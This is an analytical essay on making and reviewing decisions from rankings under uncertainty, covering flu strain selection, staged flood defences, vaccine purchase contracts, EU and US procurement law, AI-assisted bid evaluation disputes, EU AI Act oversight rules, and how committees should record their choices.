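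Even with one mRNA vaccine approved, WHO still chose strains for the northern hemisphere in February 2026, because most manufacturers need the months before flu season to make their vaccines. A committee could keep the February date for egg-based vaccines and choose again in summer for mRNA vaccines. This would protect against a wrong forecast because the two vaccines could contain different strains and the second choice could use newer data. Regulators would have to accept vaccines with different strains in one season, and people under 50 in the US would for now have only the vaccines chosen in February.

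### Plans that change at a trigger

Flood defences have lead times of decades, and some engineers now commit to them in stages. They follow an adaptive pathway, a planned sequence of actions in which each later step depends on what happens. Planners choose which quantities to monitor (signposts) and the values at which the next step must begin (triggers).

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, is a leading example. London relies on the Thames Barrier, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The agency set out several routes for different amounts of sea-level rise, rather than immediately starting on a much larger barrier that might prove unnecessary or waiting until the old one was inadequate. All the routes begin with maintaining and improving the existing defences, and the agency regularly reviews its signposts to see which route still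 fits. A 2023 update set a 2050 deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier, 15 years earlier than in the original plan. The Dutch Delta Programme uses the same approach for flood protection and fresh water.

The trigger has to come well before the danger. If defences work until the sea has risen by some limit, planners should act when the rise reaches:

trigger = limit − (rate of rise × time needed to build)

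Suppose a barrier is adequate up to 90 cm of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work must start at 70 cm. If it might rise by 2 cm a year, work must start at 50 cm. Planners still have to decide which rate to plan for under deep uncertainty, but they can revise that decision as measurements come in.

PREDAC's rule of recommending a new strain once its cluster passes 15% of viruses is a trigger of this kind, but flu variants spread much faster than the sea rises. If a variant at 15% grows by 20% a fortnight relative to its rivals, it will make up about 65% of viruses after six months and 95% after a year. A manufacturer that starts work at 15% will therefore deliver the new vaccine after the variant has become dominant. A lower trigger would give manufacturers more time, but it would also lead to more vaccine changes for variants that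 later die out.

A flu committee could stage its order too. Suppose it orders vaccines for half the population now and for the other half once it knows which future it faces, and loses nothing by waiting. If it starts with A, expected protection is 50.3 and the largest regret is 12.5. If it starts with B, the figures are 47.8 and 7.5. The gap in expected protection falls from 5 points to 2.5, so the dispute over the ranking matters half as much.

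By expected value, though, staging the order is never best in this simple case. If delay reduces protection by less than 12%, the committee should hold the whole order, and if it reduces protection by more, the committee should order everything now. Staging makes sense when delay harms some people more than others, because those at highest risk can get the early doses, or when factories can't make all the doses at once.

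A trigger is useful only if people act when it is reached and not before. PREDAC's developers acted before their trigger in 2017, and they were wrong. Before an FDA visit, employees at Emergent's factory removed tags that marked vaccine batches for possible quality problems, according to a congressional report described by Maryland Matters. In both cases, the people in charge of the warning level had a reason to depart from it. An official who has promised to build a costly barrier when the 70 cm trigger is reached will have similar reasons to ask for one more year of measurements.

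### Sharing the risk with manufacturers

A manufacturer that builds a factory before its vaccine is approved may lose the whole investment. Suppose the factory costs £100 million and the vaccine has a one-in-four chance of success. The company needs to earn £400 million from a success to break even on average, so it may prefer to wait for the trial results.

Under an advance purchase agreement, the buyer commits to a particular company before approval and usually pays part of the cost upfront, in return for the right to a certain number of doses at an agreed price. If the buyer puts a non-refundable £60 million into the factory, the company needs only £160 million from a success. The buyer's average cost is still £60 million plus a quarter of £160 million, or £100 million. The agreement shifts risk from the company to the buyer but doesn't reduce the total, and the buyer gains mainly because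 production starts sooner. If the upfront payment is refundable, it works more like a loan, and the company again bears the loss from a failure.

An advance market commitment leaves that loss with the companies. Funders promise to pay a good price for any vaccine that meets a published standard, and they pay nothing if no vaccine succeeds. The first large one began in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help poorer countries buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. Companies received extra money for early doses and agreed to a low long-term price. Suitable vaccines were already close to completion, so the scheme tested whether such promises increase production but was only a weak test of whether they lead to new inventions. Funders don't have to rank the candidates, but they do have to specify what counts as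 a good enough vaccine before one exists.

Neither arrangement helps much if the contract is badly written. Most of the EU's contracts had no specific terms for supply problems, and four of the 11 stated that the company was not liable for late deliveries. In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered 30 million doses instead of 120 million. The EU had to sue, and a judge in Brussels ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing one. Later contracts were stricter, and four of them reduced the price of late doses.

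A buyer can also commit to too much. In May 2021 the EU agreed to buy 900 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech for 2022 and 2023. This made it mainly dependent on one supplier, after it had worked to spread its risk across eight. The European Commission chose this supplier because it had delivered reliably. That record was good evidence about future deliveries, but not about how many doses people would still want two years later.

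Options let buyers reserve doses without having to buy them. Nearly half of the 4.6 billion doses in the EU's contracts were optional or additional, and its contract with Sanofi and GSK didn't oblige member states to buy any. Options still cost money, however. Sanofi and GSK received a down payment, and the UK paid a £65 million deposit for access to up to 27 million doses through COVAX, an international purchasing scheme. The deposit insured the UK against the failure of its own contracts. Those contracts didn't fail, and the UK gave away nearly all of the roughly 15 million doses it took from COVAX.

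## What committees and public buyers must answer for

Most public buyers have much less freedom than the British officials who bought Covid-19 vaccines, while WHO's flu advisers have more. So anyone reviewing a choice that went wrong has to find out how much freedom the decision-makers had to depart from the ranking.

### How far a ranking binds

An advisory committee's ranking usually binds no one. WHO's advisers may recommend the virus ranked fourth on a list, and a regulator may act without its own committee, as the FDA did in 2025. Committee members mainly owe an account of what they considered. The US law on advisory committees requires detailed minutes with copies of every report a committee receives, so a ranking given to such a committee becomes part of its records.

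A European public buyer has to follow the ranking its own criteria produce. The EU's 2014 procurement directive makes buyers announce their award criteria, and normally the weight of each, before suppliers bid. If supplier X scores highest, the buyer can't choose supplier Y because an official trusts Y more. It can reject X on a permitted ground, such as a very low price that X can't explain, or it can cancel the tender. Officials use their judgement when they set the weights and award points for quality, but not after adding up the points. If a poor formula lets a very low bid with no chance of winning reverse the order of the top two, the buyer has to accept the new winner.

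A public buyer should also, in principle, fix its scoring method before opening the bids, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *TNS Dimarso* (2016). The court held that the buyer need not publish the detailed method, but that the method must not alter the announced criteria or weights. A buyer that opened the bids and then picked an AI model to score them would probably break the rule on timing.

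In the US, an official can make a mistake by simply following the scores. The codified FAR requires the official to compare the proposals against all the criteria in the solicitation and to document the reasons for any trade-off, including what the government gains by paying more. The official doesn't have to quantify the trade-off. LaChance summarises an Air Force competition in which the award rested entirely on a comparison of point scores. GAO, which rules on bid protests, recommended a new trade-off.

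An official who gives written reasons can look beyond the ratings. In GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), evaluators rated both leading bidders for a contract to support testing at the Army's White Sands Missile Range "outstanding" on the most important factor. The official compared the strengths behind those ratings and found that Southwest Range Services had five "significant strengths" to Trax's one. The official chose Southwest's $449.4 million bid over Trax's $420.0 million bid, and GAO upheld the decision to pay the 7% premium.

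GAO also upheld a 16% premium in *TechGlobal, Inc* (2026). NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, had asked for IT support without mentioning AI. It then favoured one bidder partly for planning to use Google's Gemini AI to keep help-desk procedures up to date. GAO accepted this because maintaining those procedures was one of the tasks NOAA had listed. A US buyer may therefore count an unannounced point if it is clearly connected to an announced criterion.

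US buyers can also commit to following a ranking. According to SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation*, the Defense Intelligence Agency promised one order to the bidder with the highest technical evaluation, provided the price was fair and reasonable. GAO's *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026) sustained protests from two losing bidders because the agency had documented its evaluation poorly and treated the bidders unequally. Even when the top rank decides the award, the agency must be able to show how it ranked the bidders.

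| | What the top rank obliges them to do | How they can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's flu advisers | Nothing | Recommend another virus |
| US official making a trade-off | Compare the proposals as well as the scores | Document why another bid is worth its price |
| European public buyer | Award the contract to the top bidder | Reject the bid on a permitted ground, or cancel |

### Procurement rules under revision

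On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the EU's three main procurement directives (Jones Day). Buyers can now award a contract on price alone without explaining why (Clifford Chance, 2026). Under the proposal, quality would have to count for at least 30% of the score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts, unless the buyer explained its different approach (The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*). A minimum weight wouldn't by itself prevent rank reversal. Such laws can take up to two years to pass (McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*), so the 2014 rules still apply.

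US agencies adopt the rewritten FAR text through "deviations", formal departures from the codified version, and *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that final rules are still to come. The new Part 15 moves evaluation and award into subpart 15.2, and officials also get a companion guide with practical advice (SAME, 2026). NOAA ran its IT competition under another overhauled part, and GAO still reviewed whether the evaluation was reasonable and consistent with the solicitation. An official who departs from the ratings should therefore still expect to justify the decision in writing, but has to check which text governs the solicitation.

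### AI in the evaluation of bids

Albania has the best-known AI system in public procurement, though the system doesn't seem to have judged any bids yet. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, an AI-generated character, as a minister and said that it would oversee procurement to reduce corruption. Diella's first speech in parliament included the line that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

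Albanian law gives AI a smaller role than Diella's title suggests. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) lists the four uses that a 2024 amendment allows: drafting tender documents, supporting electronic purchasing and auctions, pausing or resuming a tender after a complaint, and monitoring contracts. The list doesn't include scoring ordinary bids, and the amendment doesn't specify which institution is liable when a system goes wrong. Brojka describes the announcement about Diella as political communication.

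More than a year later, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system (the speech appears in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency; Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* dates it to 17 November 2026). Diella is to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, and bids will be evaluated under its "supervision", but people will still make the decisions. The plan does not specify what an evaluator who disagrees with Diella should do.

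Whoever controls such a system could influence every award. The journalism network OCCRP reports that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders (24 Orë, *OCCRP*). The data could be a problem even if the operators are honest. Brojka warns that a model trained on past awards shaped by hidden corruption would favour the same bidders and make their success look legitimate.

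Brazil uses AI for a safer task. Its federal comptroller's system, Alice, checks tenders for signs of fraud and doesn't choose the winners. A false alarm from Alice wastes an auditor's time, whereas a wrong bid score can make a company lose the contract. Most AI in procurement also supports work done before the tender, such as planning. In an OECD survey that Brojka cites, this was true of 54% of the models, while 31% supported the tender itself.

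Several recent US Defense Department solicitations state that AI will help evaluate bids, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) quotes a warning from one solicitation, "Any generated report data is not saved." A losing bidder would have no way to find out what was in the tool's report to the people who make the final decision in that competition.

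Trax took its case to the US Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026, alleging that the Army's AI tool had made up facts about its bid. The Army had marked Trax down for planning to copy the missile range's organisation when it reassigned existing staff. Trax says its proposal mentioned this idea only once, in a different section, and the Army concedes that it marked Trax down by mistake. Nobody has proved that an AI tool caused the mistake. Trax also complains that the Army's records don't show whether a person or a tool identified the strengths in the winning bid.

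GAO found in May that the false weakness did no harm, because the official's comparison of the two bids never relied on it. Trax argues that removing it could have changed the award, given the $29.4 million difference in price. Without the official's written reasons, nobody could tell whether the mistake had affected the choice.

A second bidder, Salient CRGT, alleged that a Defense Department agency had used AI instead of human evaluators. GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned in January 2026, seemingly because Salient lacked the information to support it, according to Burr & Forman. Salient would have struggled anyway, since its bid had lower ratings than the winner's and cost $78 million more (GAO, *Salient CRGT, Inc*, 2026).

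By August 2026, neither dispute had produced a ruling on how far evaluators may rely on AI. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest will probably succeed because the agency failed to document its decision. National Law Review notes that some evaluators may also be using AI without permission, and that bidders may first learn of it when the agency explains why they lost.

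### UKRI's rules for research grants

Research funders have more freedom than public buyers to set their own selection methods. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, began introducing eight changes to its grant assessment in October 2026. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031 while "maintaining the centrality of human judgment". Its staff will test rejecting some applications before peer review. UKRI will also try scoring applications on several weighted criteria, to balance excellence against the strategic aims of each funding round. If it publishes the weights in advance, its panels will be in a position closer to that of a European public buyer.

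UKRI will begin its work on AI assessment with a retrospective trial that compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This is a cautious first step, but like the grant studies described earlier, it can measure only agreement with past decisions. The trial could still show which kinds of application the AI and people disagree on, and UKRI could then have experts review those applications again without knowing either decision.

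### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

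These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation published on 24 July, according to Cooley. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

That list includes university admissions, hiring and credit scores for individuals, but not scoring companies' bids or choosing vaccine strains. Many people who receive ranked lists will therefore never come under Article 14. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare work for a person to review. A supplier might describe almost any ranking this way, even one that its users nearly always follow.

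The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, kept the weights secret, and maintained that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender alone would be responsible for a score that only the agency could explain.

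EU law generally gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects. The exceptions include explicit consent, but even then people can ask for a human to intervene. This right protects individuals, so a company that loses a tender can't use it. A researcher might be able to use it if an EU funder rejected their fellowship application because of a model's score.

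The court's reasoning is also useful where the law doesn't apply. If a committee almost always adopts the first choice in a ranking, the modellers who supplied it can't fairly say that they only give advice. The same goes for WHO when regulators routinely follow its recommendations.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green reviewed 41 policies with this requirement in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). They rely on people to catch a model's errors, which the evidence suggests people do badly. The promise of oversight then helps governments justify using tools that are too flawed. When a tool fails, the blame can fall on the person overseeing it, who had little chance of preventing the error.

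The bail judges' overrides were mostly no better than chance, which supports the first part of this. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that some overseers do catch errors, as the child-welfare staff apparently did. Another is that the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and record-keeping, so human oversight doesn't make a system lawful if it fails those standards. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to allow for their failures, for example by having several people decide together.

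Green's test is practical where decisions are frequent, and the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 trial was similar. A flu committee would need decades to collect as much evidence, and a committee choosing an H5 vaccine could never collect that much.

The objection is also weaker for these committees, because WHO's advisers would have to choose a strain even if no model existed. Laux distinguishes people whose judgement is part of making a decision from people who only correct a machine's decision. Green's criticism applies mostly to the second group, but it would also apply to flu advisers if they came to do little more than approve the top-ranked strain.

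### Judging a choice by its result

Someone who reviews a choice usually knows how it turned out, and this knowledge distorts the review, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments.

In one case, students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. By these figures, that was a good bet, because a 92% chance of 15 more years averages 13.8 years, compared with 10 years without surgery. The students rated the decision higher when they read that the man had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Students whom the researchers asked said outcomes shouldn't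 affect such ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

In experiments with money gambles, the students also judged a decision more favorably when the rejected option had turned out badly. Critics of a flu committee can imagine that a rejected vaccine would have worked perfectly.

A bad result can still be relevant, though. The students had all the doctor's information, but a reviewer of a real choice may not know whether the forecast behind it was any good. Suppose a flu committee chooses candidate A because the model gives the first future a 70% chance, and that future doesn't happen. Before the season, reviewers thought there was a one-in-five chance that the model was overconfident and the true figure was 40%. The failure was twice as likely if the true figure was 40% (60% against 30%),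 so reviewers should raise their estimate of the chance that the model was overconfident to one in three, which is a reason to check the model but not to condemn the committee.

Many results together are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the model gave a 70% chance to the outcome it favoured in each of ten independent seasons, and that outcome happened in three or fewer. An accurate model would do that badly about 1% of the time.

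### Answering for the process or for the result

People can think harder when they know they will have to explain themselves, but only under some conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they form an opinion and expect a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending the choice.

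According to the review, people who must justify how they decided tend to weigh the options more evenly, while those who must answer for results are more likely to keep investing in a failing project they chose. Fear of punishment may also push a committee towards following the ranking, as Albright's work on judges suggests.

In a later study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the latter group was better at sharing knowledge that helped other people.

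These findings are compatible, because the forecasters made many predictions and could learn from how they turned out. Modellers who forecast the spread of dozens of flu variants can fairly answer for their results. A committee that makes two choices a year can't learn nearly as much from the outcomes, so it should answer mainly for how it made those choices. GAO already reviews bid protests this way. It checks whether the evaluation was reasonable, followed the stated criteria and was backed by adequate reasons, but doesn't redo the evaluation or ask whether the winner will perform well.

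Process accountability has its own weakness, because people can produce the right paperwork after making up their minds. A record is much better evidence if they wrote each part before they had a reason to adjust it.

### What the record should hold

For a fair review, the committee needs to write down five things, some of them before its members see the ranking.

| Entry | When to write it | What a reviewer can learn from it |
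|---|---|---|
| How much each kind of mistake matters | Before seeing the ranking | Whether members chose their values to suit a candidate |
| Each member's own order and probabilities | Before seeing the ranking | Whether members anchored on the model, and who disagreed |
| The full list, with scores, errors, model version and date of the data | On receiving it | What the committee knew, and which options the modellers left out |
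| The model's probabilities, with a range | On receiving them | Whether the choice fitted the forecast, and later whether the forecast was any good |
| The reasons for following or overriding the list | Before announcing the choice | Which fact the model lacked, and why anyone thought that it mattered |

If only overrides needed an explanation, members could avoid the work by agreeing with the model.

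Of everything in the record, people will most want to change the probabilities later. After a bad season, critics will say the danger was obvious, and committee members may remember having had doubts. Anyone can check both claims against the probabilities written down in February. If an AI tool helped to prepare the list, the record should also include what it produced and who checked it, which would have answered much of Trax's complaint.

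Members may write less candidly in a full record if they expect to read their words in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The secretariat could keep individual estimates confidential until the season is over, or publish them without names, though lawyers might still obtain them. Bidders' prices and methods would also need protection, and GAO removes such details from the decisions it publishes.

### A good choice that turns out badly

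Suppose nine members rank the candidates privately, and six put A first. They put the chance of the first future between 60% and 75%. The committee has already agreed to count every unprotected person equally, so A is the better choice only if that chance is above 55%. The model then estimates it at 70%, with a range of 50% to 80%. Nobody has a relevant fact that the model lacks, and the committee recommends A. The second future happens, and A protects 20% of people, when B would have protected about 40%.

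The record shows that the committee's choice followed from both the members' own estimates and the model's, and that they knowingly accepted a 30% risk of this kind of season. A reviewer who knew only the result would see just that they had chosen the worst of the three candidates. A reviewer who read the record could still object to their values. Someone who wanted to limit regret, or who relied on the bottom of the model's range, would have chosen B. But the committee could have debated that objection in February, and the bad season doesn't make it stronger.

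The same record could also show that the process was bad. If one member had written down 45% because of a new antibody test, and the minutes showed no discussion of the test, the committee would be at fault for not discussing it. It would be equally at fault if the first future had arrived and A had done well.

Suppose a second committee had the same forecast but chose B, and newspapers praised its foresight when the second future arrived. If its record shows that members agreed beforehand to count losses in bad seasons double, B was a sound choice, because A would then have been better only if the first future had at least a 71% chance, and the forecast gave it 70%. If the record shows equal weights, a 70% estimate and no reason for overriding the recommendation, the committee gave up five points of expected protection and was lucky.

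Reviewers find it hard to ignore a result even when they try, so the best time to review a choice is before there is one. Losing bidders in the US have to protest soon after an award, so GAO usually rules before anyone knows how the winner will perform. In the NOAA case, GAO ruled just over three months after the announcement. Outside experts also have enough time between a flu committee's recommendation and the flu season to read the record and publish their judgment.
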